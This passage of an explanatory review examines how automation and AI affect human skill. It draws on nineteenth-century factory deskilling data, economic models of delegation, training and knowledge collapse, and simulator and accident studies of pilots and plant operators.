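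Most of the rest of the deskilling is associated with the division of labour. The average worker in a hand shop performed 49% of the operations needed to make a product, compared with 9% in a factory. When Atack and colleagues added this difference to their analysis, it accounted for about 45% of the deskilling. Larger-scale production accounted for another 17%, while the share accounted for by powered machinery fell to 8% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They do not claim that scale or the division of labour caused these shares of the deskilling, because they had no equivalent of the sorted words for either.

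Still, the result is plausible. Factories had been dividing up work long before steam power was common, as railways and canals opened larger markets to them. Census returns from 1850 to 1880 also fit this explanation. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo (2014) found that American firms with steam power employed a larger proportion of unskilled workers, but that the link disappeared among firms of similar size. Smith's account of pin-makers, who lost the rest of their craft without any engine, fits the period better than Ure's account of overlookers.

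The 1899 study probably exaggerates how common deskilling was, because the agents sought out the most advanced factories and compared them with the most old-fashioned workshops. It was also bound to miss new kinds of skilled work, because it could compare only operations that existed under both methods. This left out any step the factories had introduced, and the government had already excluded products such as bicycles that nobody had ever made by hand.

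### Where skill rose

Katz and Margo counted the jobs that such a comparison leaves out. They used census records to work out the occupations of Americans aged ten and over, including children and enslaved people, whose work the census recorded badly or not at all.

| Share of workers | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3.1% | 11.9% | 6.9% | 19.7% |
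| Skilled manual | 39.4% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Operatives and unskilled (with service workers in the whole economy) | 57.5% | 65.4% | 28.7% | 37.9% |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 23.9% | 16.6% |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 28.8% | 13.9% |

Craftsmen's share of manufacturing jobs fell sharply, as the traditional account holds, but the share of managers and clerks grew slightly more than that of operatives and labourers. A large factory needed people to keep its accounts, organise its sales and supervise its staff, work that a master shoemaker had done himself or not done at all. The pay of managers and clerks also rose modestly relative to other workers' between 1820 and 1880, which suggests that employers wanted more of them than they could easily find.

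In the economy as a whole, craftsmen's share of the workforce did not fall, because manufacturing was growing and the growing cities needed carpenters and bricklayers. The share of low-skilled workers did fall, entirely because the share of farm labourers fell so much. Many families must have left farm work for factory jobs, although the census figures only give shares of the workforce at different dates and do not follow individuals.

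Whether moving from a farm to a factory was a step up depends on what counts as skill. American statisticians classed machine operatives as "semi-skilled" and farm hands as labourers, so the workforce seemed to gain skill whenever somebody made that move. Braverman had a good objection to this: managing a team of horses is at least as hard to learn as driving a truck. His objection barely affects the results of Atack and colleagues, who group operatives with labourers, or the broad categories of Katz and Margo, who treat both as low-skilled. It matters more for HISCLASS, which classes shepherds, but not weavers, as unskilled.

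Operatives also needed skill. Katz and Margo note that learning to run their machines productively took less time than an apprenticeship but was far from trivial. Factories also needed workers to maintain the machines. One sewing-machine factory in the 1899 study employed three machinists among its 57 workers to make dies and keep the machinery in order, and they were among the better paid.

In England, steam power seems to have been associated with a more skilled workforce. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf (2016), in *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution*, compared the number of steam engines installed in each county by 1800 with the occupations of 2.6 million men in the baptism registers of 1813 to 1820. Counties with more engines had fewer unskilled men and more engineers, wrights, machine makers and instrument makers.

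Engines may have gone to places that already had skilled workmen, so de Pleijt and colleagues used the location of coal-bearing rock, which made steam cheap and which no local workforce could have influenced, to estimate the engines' effect. The results held up and were large. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of engines lowered the unskilled share by 0.78 of a standard deviation and raised the share of highly skilled mechanics by 0.91. Coal might have affected occupations in other ways, for instance by attracting ironworks, though the results also held after controlling for a range of other differences between counties. The comparison also doesn't show whether steam taught local men new trades or drew skilled men in from elsewhere.

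Literacy was no higher in counties with many engines, and the literacy gap between men and women was wider there. Lancashire had 265 engines, while neighbouring Westmorland had none and had five times as many schools per person. At least at first, the working skills that industry rewarded were evidently not those taught in classrooms.

That changed around the end of the nineteenth century. Katz and Margo summarise Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz's 1998 explanation. Steam-driven factories needed many unskilled workers to shovel coal and carry materials. Electric power and continuous production removed much of the carrying. The new plants used more machinery for each unskilled worker, and employers wanted people with formal schooling, even for manual jobs. In the twentieth century, demand for educated workers grew faster than demand for others in every decade except possibly the 1940s. From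 the late 1980s, jobs in the middle of the skill range began to shrink relative to those above and below, much as craftsmen's jobs had shrunk in nineteenth-century factories.

So machines do not always reduce the skill of work. Between 1850 and 1910, the same economy had fewer jobs for shoemakers and more for clerks, though the clerks' skills could not replace the shoemakers'.

### From jobs to people

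If a shoemaker in Lynn, Massachusetts, then the centre of the American shoe trade, gave up his workshop to tend a stitching machine, his move would count as a loss of skill on his first morning in the factory, and would count the same ten years later. Such men probably did lose some of their ability over those years, but nobody tested them to find out.

In a footnote, Atack and colleagues distinguish a craftsman like him from an operative who never learned the hand method. The history supports never-skilling more than skill decay, since the typical operative was not a former artisan. If people learn a craft mainly by doing the work, fewer young people will learn it once factories stop offering that work. (The recent fall in junior hiring has raised the same fear about office work.) But this too is an inference from the number of jobs, because nobody recorded how many people could still make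 a shoe.

The best evidence on whether people could have returned to hand production is in the government's account of its own fieldwork. Its agents found hand methods still in use for only about a quarter of the products, usually in rural areas. For the rest, they had to search for employers or workmen who had once made the article by hand and could describe how they did it. In one case the information dated from 1813. So by the 1890s much of the knowledge behind ordinary goods was no longer in regular use, though it survived in people who could set out the work operation by operation. Their descriptions don't establish whether they could have gone back to hand work, or taught enough others in an emergency.

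The machine method took on average 17% of the time that the hand method took for the same operation. At that rate, a country that gave up its factories would also have needed roughly six times as many hours of work to make the same goods, a rough measure of the dependence that Butler described in *Erewhon*.

The nineteenth century provides little evidence for the modern claim that people lose control of the machines they depend on. Many workers lost control over their own work, as Marx said, and some of them broke machines in protest. But owners could shut a factory whenever they liked. When an engine failed, there were mechanics to repair it, and in England the places with the most engines had the most mechanics.

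Anyone who expects AI to repeat this history has to assume that it will leave people similar work. Factory machines took over cutting and stitching, while people still designed and mended the machines and judged the results. In the matched operations, overseeing was the second most common kind of work that the machines of the 1890s could not do, just behind "making". Atack and colleagues remark that such work, which depended on human judgement, resisted automation until the recent arrival of AI. This history therefore does not show what happens to people's ability to check a machine when a machine does the checking too.

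## Economic models of skill that is no longer practised

Nineteenth-century factory owners let crafts lapse because machines made the same goods more cheaply, and most of them had no reason to regret it. Economists can describe this choice as a trade-off: a person who delegates work gains output now but may lose skill later. Someone who judges both effects correctly may still sensibly let the skill go. Models help to show what has to go wrong for that decision to be a mistake, and who is harmed by it.

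### A worked example

Take a woman who prepares tax returns and buys a machine that can prepare them too. All the numbers in her case are invented. Her skill, S, is 1 when she is in full practice. Each year she keeps 80% of it and regains up to 20% through practice, depending on the share of the work, a, that she delegates:

S(t+1) = 0.8·S(t) + 0.2·(1 − a)

If she does everything herself, a is 0 and her skill stays at 1. If she delegates nine returns in ten, a is 0.9, and her skill falls to 0.82 after one year and about 0.39 after five. It would eventually settle at 0.1, the share of the work she still does.

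Suppose that a return is worth 1.3 when the machine prepares it, 1.0 when a fully skilled person does, and S when she prepares it with skill S. She gains 0.3 on every return she delegates, compared with preparing it at full skill. When the machine is down, she has to prepare the return herself, and after five years that return is worth 0.39 instead of 1.3. Outages therefore cancel her gain only if the machine is unavailable about a third of the time. Few office machines are unavailable that often, though a single failure that hit every tax office in the week before the deadline would do far more harm than its share of the year's hours suggests.

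Now suppose that the machine is always available but gets 2% of returns wrong, and that she catches each error with probability S. At full skill she catches them all. After five years she misses about 61% of them, so roughly 1.2% of the delegated returns go out with an unnoticed error. This wipes out her gain if each missed error costs as much as about 25 returns are worth, which might easily happen if a wrong return leads to a fine. The table shows how her gain disappears if a missed error costs the value of exactly 25 returns.

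| Years of delegating | Her skill | Machine errors she misses | Gain per delegated return, after missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 18% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 53% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 61% | 0.00 |

Delegating leaves her better off for four years, but it will seem to do so for longer because she doesn't know about the errors she misses. Her accounts will show a gain of 0.30 every year until the fines arrive. By then it is hard to go back, because another five years of doing everything by hand would bring her skill up to only about 0.80.

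The example understates the benefit of delegating in one respect, because it assumes that a skilled person working alone never makes a serious error. If she used to let a serious error through in 1% of returns, a missed error would have to cost the equivalent of about 140 returns before delegating became a mistake. The example also assumes that catching an error takes the same skill as doing the work, which isn't true of every job.

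Slower decay delays the harm but doesn't change how bad it eventually gets. If she lost 5% of her skill a year instead of 20%, a missed error would have to cost about 74 returns to cancel her gain in the fifth year. But her skill would still end up at 0.1, because its final level depends on the share of the work she keeps for herself. At that level, an error costing about 17 returns is enough to cancel her gain.

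The case against delegating therefore rests more on costly errors that nobody notices than on outages. An outage is obvious and she can count the hours she loses to it, but she cannot put a figure on errors she has not seen.

### How fast aircraft makers forget

Psychologists have measured how skill decays in individuals, including pilots, while economists have mostly studied companies. Their best-known case is Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Each plane a manufacturer builds usually takes fewer hours of labour than the one before, a textbook example of learning by doing, but Lockheed's hours per plane rose again after it cut production. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, explained this by supposing that a company's stock of experience wears away unless production renews it. He estimated the loss at roughly 4% a month, or nearly two-fifths in a year. At that rate the tax preparer's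 skill would fall to about 0.18 in five years.

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski disputed this explanation. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker, and knew what happens on an assembly line when production slows. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that the three first looked at strikes at both companies. In a strike, workers stop practising, but managers and supervisors stay and keep production going. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which suggests that individual workers forgot a little and the organisation forgot hardly anything.

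They then built a model of production that included parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft. Grounded aircraft mattered because airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes to repair them. The model closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, leaving little that forgetting could explain. The evidence on the L-1011 is weaker because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute. They concluded that forgetting exists but matters much less than earlier work had suggested.

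Their objection is a good one, and it makes Benkard's figure look more like an upper limit than a typical rate. But strikes are short, and the managers who remember how to build the plane still work at the firm, so strikes provide little evidence about a firm that has let a machine do the work for ten years while those managers retired. Benkard's slowdown is not a close match either, because a company can lose experience when workers leave even if none of them forgets anything.

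Companies can also respond to the risk of losing skill. *Learning by doing, organizational forgetting, and industry dynamics*, by Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, models competing firms that learn from production and forget without it. Together, learning and forgetting can lead firms to price aggressively, partly because a sale at a low price still keeps the workforce in practice. A firm that understands this will sometimes pay to keep its skill, as long as it is the one that would suffer from losing it.

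### Who pays to train the next expert

The tax preparer bears the whole loss from her own decline in skill. In many professions the gain and the loss fall on different people, because an expert may train at one firm and spend her career at another. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* argues that Goldman has little reason to spend millions training analysts if JPMorgan can hire them afterwards.

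Firms have usually got round this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, and the associate accepts lower pay at first because she is learning a skill. Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, describes the same bargain in Kellogg Insight's *Are apprentices an endangered species?*, in which a master agrees to train an apprentice, who then is paid less than his work is worth for a while.

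If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the revenue that paid for the training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training an associate now costs the firm $100,000 more than she brings in. The training would add $500,000 to the value of her work over her career, but the firm expects to receive only $80,000 of this, because most associates leave and the rest ask for higher pay. The firm sensibly stops training, and a net gain of $400,000 is lost. The firm saves money by automating junior work, but the associate, the firms that would have hired her and the clients she would have served lose the benefit of her expertise. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Each firm may count on hiring experts trained by its rivals, but if every firm does so, there will be no experts to hire.

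Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when the bargain between senior and junior survives. In the current version, the answer depends on the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number, e (about 2.72), the career is at least as profitable as it was before AI arrived, and training lasts for a fixed time. Below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, because nobody will work for low pay to learn what the AI can already do. Training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may destroy the career.

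For example, if a novice who barely beats the AI produces 100 and an expert produces 300, the ratio is 3 and the career is safe. If the AI improves until a novice has to produce 150 to beat it, and the expert still produces 300, the ratio falls to 2. If the better AI also raises the expert's output to 450, the ratio returns to 3. The safety of the career therefore depends on whether AI raises experts' output as fast as it raises the output a novice needs to beat it.

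The number e comes from the mathematics, not from data on careers. Falling below the threshold puts a career at risk but does not guarantee that it will collapse. An earlier version of the paper used a slightly different ratio, between the value of a graduate working with AI and the output of AI alone. Applying either version would require establishing what AI can do without help in a real profession, and the answer would soon be out of date.

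In principle, the associate could solve the problem by paying for her own training, since she stands to gain the most from it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models why she can't. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice does routine work for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. The skill is tacit, meaning people cannot write it down and can learn it only by working alongside someone who has it. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow, because a lender cannot repossess a skill. The lowest wage they can accept is therefore zero, and all they can offer in return for training is their labour. As a result, the best experts have more applicants than places.

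When machines take over more of the routine work in this model, output rises at once, partly because machines do this work better and partly because novices whom the top experts no longer need can work for weaker experts, who could not afford any before. But output can grow more slowly in later generations. For example, if a leading surgeon who used to train four juniors now needs only two, the other two may find places with a mediocre surgeon. All four have jobs and plenty of practice, but the next generation has two fewer first-rate surgeons to train others.

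Ide shows that this can reduce the total income of present and future generations, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The damage is hard to detect because much of the current worry is about falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and that employment could hold steady while the best mentors took on fewer people.

Machines could instead speed up growth by reducing the time that each piece of work takes to supervise. The leading surgeon might then run three operating theatres instead of one, with two juniors in each, and train six people instead of four. New kinds of work that need juniors would have a similar effect. Ide reads the early evidence on AI as closer to the pessimistic case but calls it preliminary.

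The pessimistic result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that novices absorb everything their mentor knows and have no other way to learn it, so a good simulator or an AI tutor would weaken the result. The second is a wage floor that limits how much novices can pay for training. This probably constrains real trainees less than those in the model, since many, such as law and medical students, pay for their education, often with borrowed money. But it is harder to borrow for what people learn on the job, because no examination can certify it.

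### When everyone learns a little less

A firm that trains an associate knows that it is producing something valuable, but people also add to shared knowledge without meaning to. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives them less reason to make the effort that produces this knowledge. One of its examples is a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug to get her own system running again. A clear public explanation of the fix on a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, would help many others but do little for her.

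In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is worth nothing without the general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort, but they make the effort for the sake of their own case, because each person's contribution to the common stock is too small to affect her. The AI gives advice about the particular case and adds nothing to the common stock. The stock then changes according to this equation:

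1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ·E(t)) + Σ²

X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the true state of the world. E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes from one period to the next. Effort adds to general knowledge, and changes in the world make some of it out of date.

More accurate AI advice leads people to put in less effort, which reduces the stock of general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues grant that the advice cannot harm its users at the time, since they cut back their effort only because they are already well advised. Up to a point, everyone gains because the better advice outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Beyond that point, more accurate advice leaves people worse off in the long run because they know too little to use it.

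Whether knowledge can collapse altogether depends on the elasticity of people's effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. An elasticity of 2 means that effort falls by about 2% when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value in the model is 4 because, when the stock of knowledge is nearly gone, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort by half, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking.

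With an elasticity above 4, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep most of it as long as the AI is only moderately accurate. Above a certain accuracy, the long-run stock of knowledge drops abruptly to zero, however much the society started with. With an elasticity below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still reduces the stock.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model's collapse result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. The critical value of that elasticity also depends on the model's assumptions. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues loosen the link between effort on one's own case and the general knowledge it produces. If doubling the effort adds only about 40% to a person's contribution, the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8. They also point out that institutions can keep effort up, as years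 of compulsory training do in medicine. By that reasoning, collapse is less likely among doctors than among programmers who learn informally from one another.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap. Real societies contain older people who can pass on what they know, and she argues that including them would change the results about stability. They would certainly delay the decline. But the stock in this model shrinks because the world changes, not because people forget, so older people's knowledge may not fit new problems, as when a retired doctor faces a new disease.

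*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also questions the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. This is false in games and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and AI systems have already found new results. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated the objection and argue that if AI adds some general knowledge, the stock of it can still fall to a low level, though not to zero. If AI also helps people pool what they know, knowledge still runs out as AI's advice becomes more accurate, unless the pooling improves fast enough. So the warning applies best to fields such as medicine or investment, where checking an answer can take years.

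*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow as partial support for the first step. However, programmers who post less may know just as much as before, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe their own analysis as purely theoretical.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* proposes making the AI's advice deliberately less accurate as a remedy. If general knowledge had already run low, a regulator would suppress the advice completely until that knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. The paper calls this politically infeasible. A health minister, for example, would have to tell patients that their doctors will get worse advice than the machine could give. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, and it doesn't require making the advice worse. But in very large communities, society can tolerate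 AI advice twice as accurate only if the number of people who share knowledge is squared.

### Equations for the mind

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a single person's abilities in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They borrow equations from research on ageing, in which fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge) support each other. They then let AI strengthen or weaken the links between the two, with a larger effect as AI becomes more capable.

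Suppose that AI makes people's reasoning fade faster but also helps them turn reasoning into knowledge. If the benefit is proportionally smaller than the harm, both reasoning and knowledge end up lower than they would be without AI. If the benefit is more than about 1.9 times the harm, both end up higher. In between, people know more but reason less well. If AI instead only weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, and does so strongly enough, then beyond a certain level of AI capability there is no stable level for either, and both keep falling.

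Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it, and they know of no data that track people's abilities over several years of AI use. The equations can therefore produce almost any result. In one setting, a person's abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle, and fluid intelligence drops as low as 8.6 on a scale where the average is 100. Jolakoski and colleagues present this only as a mathematical possibility. The model also assumes that AI can change broad mental abilities, which Cash and colleagues had good reasons to doubt. For now, the model is more useful for identifying what to measure than as a warning.

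### What the believer in specialisation replies

None of the models of training or shared knowledge depends on how fast individuals forget. Ide's experts keep all their skill until they retire, Garicano and Rayo's threshold is a ratio of outputs, and the knowledge in the collapse model goes out of date without anyone forgetting it. Evidence that experienced people hardly lose their skill would undermine the story of the tax preparer but not these models. Evidence on who trains whom, and on how much good advice reduces learning, could refute them.

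An economist who sees only efficient specialisation here would point out that each return the tax preparer does by hand to stay sharp costs her 0.3. Most of us cannot bake bread, and we are richer for leaving it to others. Not every preparer would need to practise, either. An office of ten could keep one preparer off the machine, giving up a tenth of its gain from the machine, and she could serve the most urgent clients in an outage. If experts became scarce, their pay would rise and more young people would train.

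This reply is strong where failures are visible. A firm that loses money in every outage will pay for some fallback capacity, and it can work out how much to spend without a theory of cognition. The argument about pay is weaker, because pay rises only after employers notice the shortage, and a surgeon takes many years to train. In Ide's model, higher pay for experts does not help, because novices already want the places with the best mentors and have no money to pay for them.

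The reply is weakest where nobody notices the errors. Customers can tell when bread is bad, so they can rely on bakers without knowing how to bake. A client who cannot tell a correct tax return from a wrong one will not pay extra for a preparer who can. The one preparer who still works by hand will not catch the mistakes in her nine colleagues' returns unless the office pays her to check them. The office has little reason to do that while its accounts show a gain of 0.30 on every return.

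## Pilots and plant operators: simulator studies and accident reports

Errors at the tax office could go unnoticed for years, but airlines and chemical plants cannot wait that long to catch theirs, so they pay people to watch the machines and take over when something goes wrong. Researchers can use simulators to measure what these people can still do without the machines, and after an accident, investigators reconstruct what they did.

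### The tasks left over

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. It begins with the designer of an automated plant, who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they make a sensible job. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

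Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system well. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make a few adjustments and the output settles quickly, while a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. Operators lose their sense of how much to adjust, and when, if they don't use it. Those who have only watched for years may therefore handle the plant like novices, and when the output swings, they will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the correction. They are also likely to be taking over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

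An operator who takes over because of an alarm also needs to know how the plant behaves in general and what it is doing now. People learn the general behavior by running the plant, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. To get a feel for the plant's current state, operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift, but an operator responding to an alarm has not had that time.

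Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. Those skills would decay, and later generations could not be expected to develop them. She had no measurements of either effect. Her paper is an argument supported by small studies of particular steps. Its best-known conclusion is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. Simulators can provide some of the practice, but they cannot reproduce unforeseen faults.

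The argument applies to some machines more than others. Bainbridge pointed out that a process that is cheap and simple to stop can shut itself down. Some failures in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds, too fast for any operator, so the response must be automatic. The operator's skill matters most when the process cannot stop and there are a few minutes to think, as in an aircraft in flight.

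### Watching a machine that works

Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for operators to monitor an automated process. Experiments from the 1940s onwards had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

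She added that operators are expected to judge whether a computer's decisions are right, even though it was installed because it makes those decisions better than they do. This goes too far as a general rule, because a pilot who cannot hold an altitude as precisely as the autopilot can still see that it is holding the wrong one. Her point about disguised faults is harder to answer. An automatic controller may keep correcting for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to control.

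Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people watch an automated system when they have other work to do. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The proportion of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

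After about twenty minutes, people with the steady routine caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than people whose routine kept changing. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this complacency. It appeared only when people had other tasks. When they only had to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This does not refute the half-hour limit, since no session was longer than half an hour. The results do suggest that a busy person soon stops checking a machine whose behaviour never seems to change.

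A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals, so a second pilot is not necessarily an independent check.

Nobody loses a skill in twenty minutes, so these experiments are not evidence of skill decay.

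### What pilots can still do by hand

The clearest test of forgetting was done before cockpits were computerised. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. They still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and at other mental parts of the job. Showing that a skill has decayed requires this kind of before-and-after comparison. However, these people had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot keeps flying with the automation on.

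In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same split among working pilots. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full flight simulator at a NASA research centre. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off.

The pilots could still handle the aircraft, though Casner and his co-authors describe them as somewhat rusty. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude once in 48 assignments on autopilot and five times in 48 by hand, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were less steady when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

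The researchers then took away the computer that follows the route and sets up each new leg, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. None of them had practised this recently, but 15 of the 16 could still tune the beacon and set a course to it. They found it much harder to keep up with the flight. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it, and three went below the lowest altitude allowed on the approach. Only one pilot completed the procedure without a significant error.

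Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Pilots who checked other instruments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

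The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but worse at working out what to do. The airspeed fault was especially hard because no instrument showed the true speed. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

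During the flights, an experimenter periodically asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. That may be right, but an inattentive pilot might perform badly that day even with his skills intact.

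The aviation research is thin evidence for how automation affects skill, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* still called it the best-established template in 2026. Casner and his co-authors tested 16 volunteers and had no earlier scores for any of them, so they could not show that anyone had declined. A real co-pilot would also point out problems, but the one in the study worked for the researchers and had instructions not to.

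### Does practice make the difference?

If automation erodes skill through lack of practice, pilots who fly by hand more often should do it better. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by the German team of Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared two groups at a large European airline who differed greatly in practice. The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month, and the 30 short-haul first officers had averaged 16.6. The airline picked almost all of them at random and put the test on their duty rosters, because volunteers might have been unusually confident fliers.

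Near the end of a simulated flight to Munich, a scripted fault disabled the autopilot, and the pilots had to follow the runway's radio beams down by hand. Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice that of the first officers.

The captains had four times the flying hours, so experience alone had not kept them accurate. But they were also 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier and were flying a much heavier aircraft, and any of these might explain the gap. A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), separated some of these possible explanations by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets on a similar approach. Fleet predicted accuracy best, with long-haul pilots doing worse, and recent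 practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because they make so few flights. The earlier comparison deliberately used similar cockpits, so greater automation does not explain why the captains were rustier. These studies suggest that skill fades without practice, and that automation is one reason people get less of it.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, came closer to isolating hand-flying. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline just after their annual licence check. They had to fly an approach on one engine in a crosswind, without automatic aids, and then abandon the landing. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but weak.

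Ebbatson found no significant relationship between pilots' total flying hours and their performance. The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month was related to performance, most clearly to how steadily he held his speed. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation between pilots on that measure. Recent practice was related to 12 of the roughly 70 measures Ebbatson examined, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Most of the 12 described how gently the pilot moved the controls rather than how far the aircraft strayed.

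Pilots often choose when to fly by hand, so the better ones may simply do it more. The fleet comparisons are less open to this objection because schedules determine most of a pilot's landings. Together, the two kinds of study make it likely that hand-flying skill fades when pilots stop practising, but the size of the effect is less certain. Casner and his co-authors counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. This limit was looser than the German team's, which may partly explain why Casner's team found handling largely intact. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported worse results. Its 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and on average performed below the standard for an American airline licence. That is troubling, but without earlier scores the study cannot show how much skill these pilots had lost.

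In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. Only 7% thought it had improved, many of them young pilots still gaining experience.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Haslbeck and colleagues describe two crashes as prominent signs of poor manual flying. Official investigators blamed the crews' handling in both, but said less about lost skill than people who cite the crashes often assume.

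On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on his rest break. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and that co-pilot kept pulling the nose up most of the time. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

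The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators (2012), criticises the co-pilot's handling, the crew's failure to diagnose the stall, and the equipment. The stall warning stopped at very low measured speeds, so it could be silent while the nose was high and sound again when the pilot correctly lowered it. The cockpit did not clearly show that the speed readings disagreed, and the display that suggests control movements may have led the pilot to keep climbing.

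The investigators found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. This is closer to never learning a skill than to losing one. Autopilots normally fly the plane at cruising height, so the co-pilots had had little chance to learn on the job. More practice at landing by hand might not have helped them much, because a jet responds differently at cruising height than it does near an airport.

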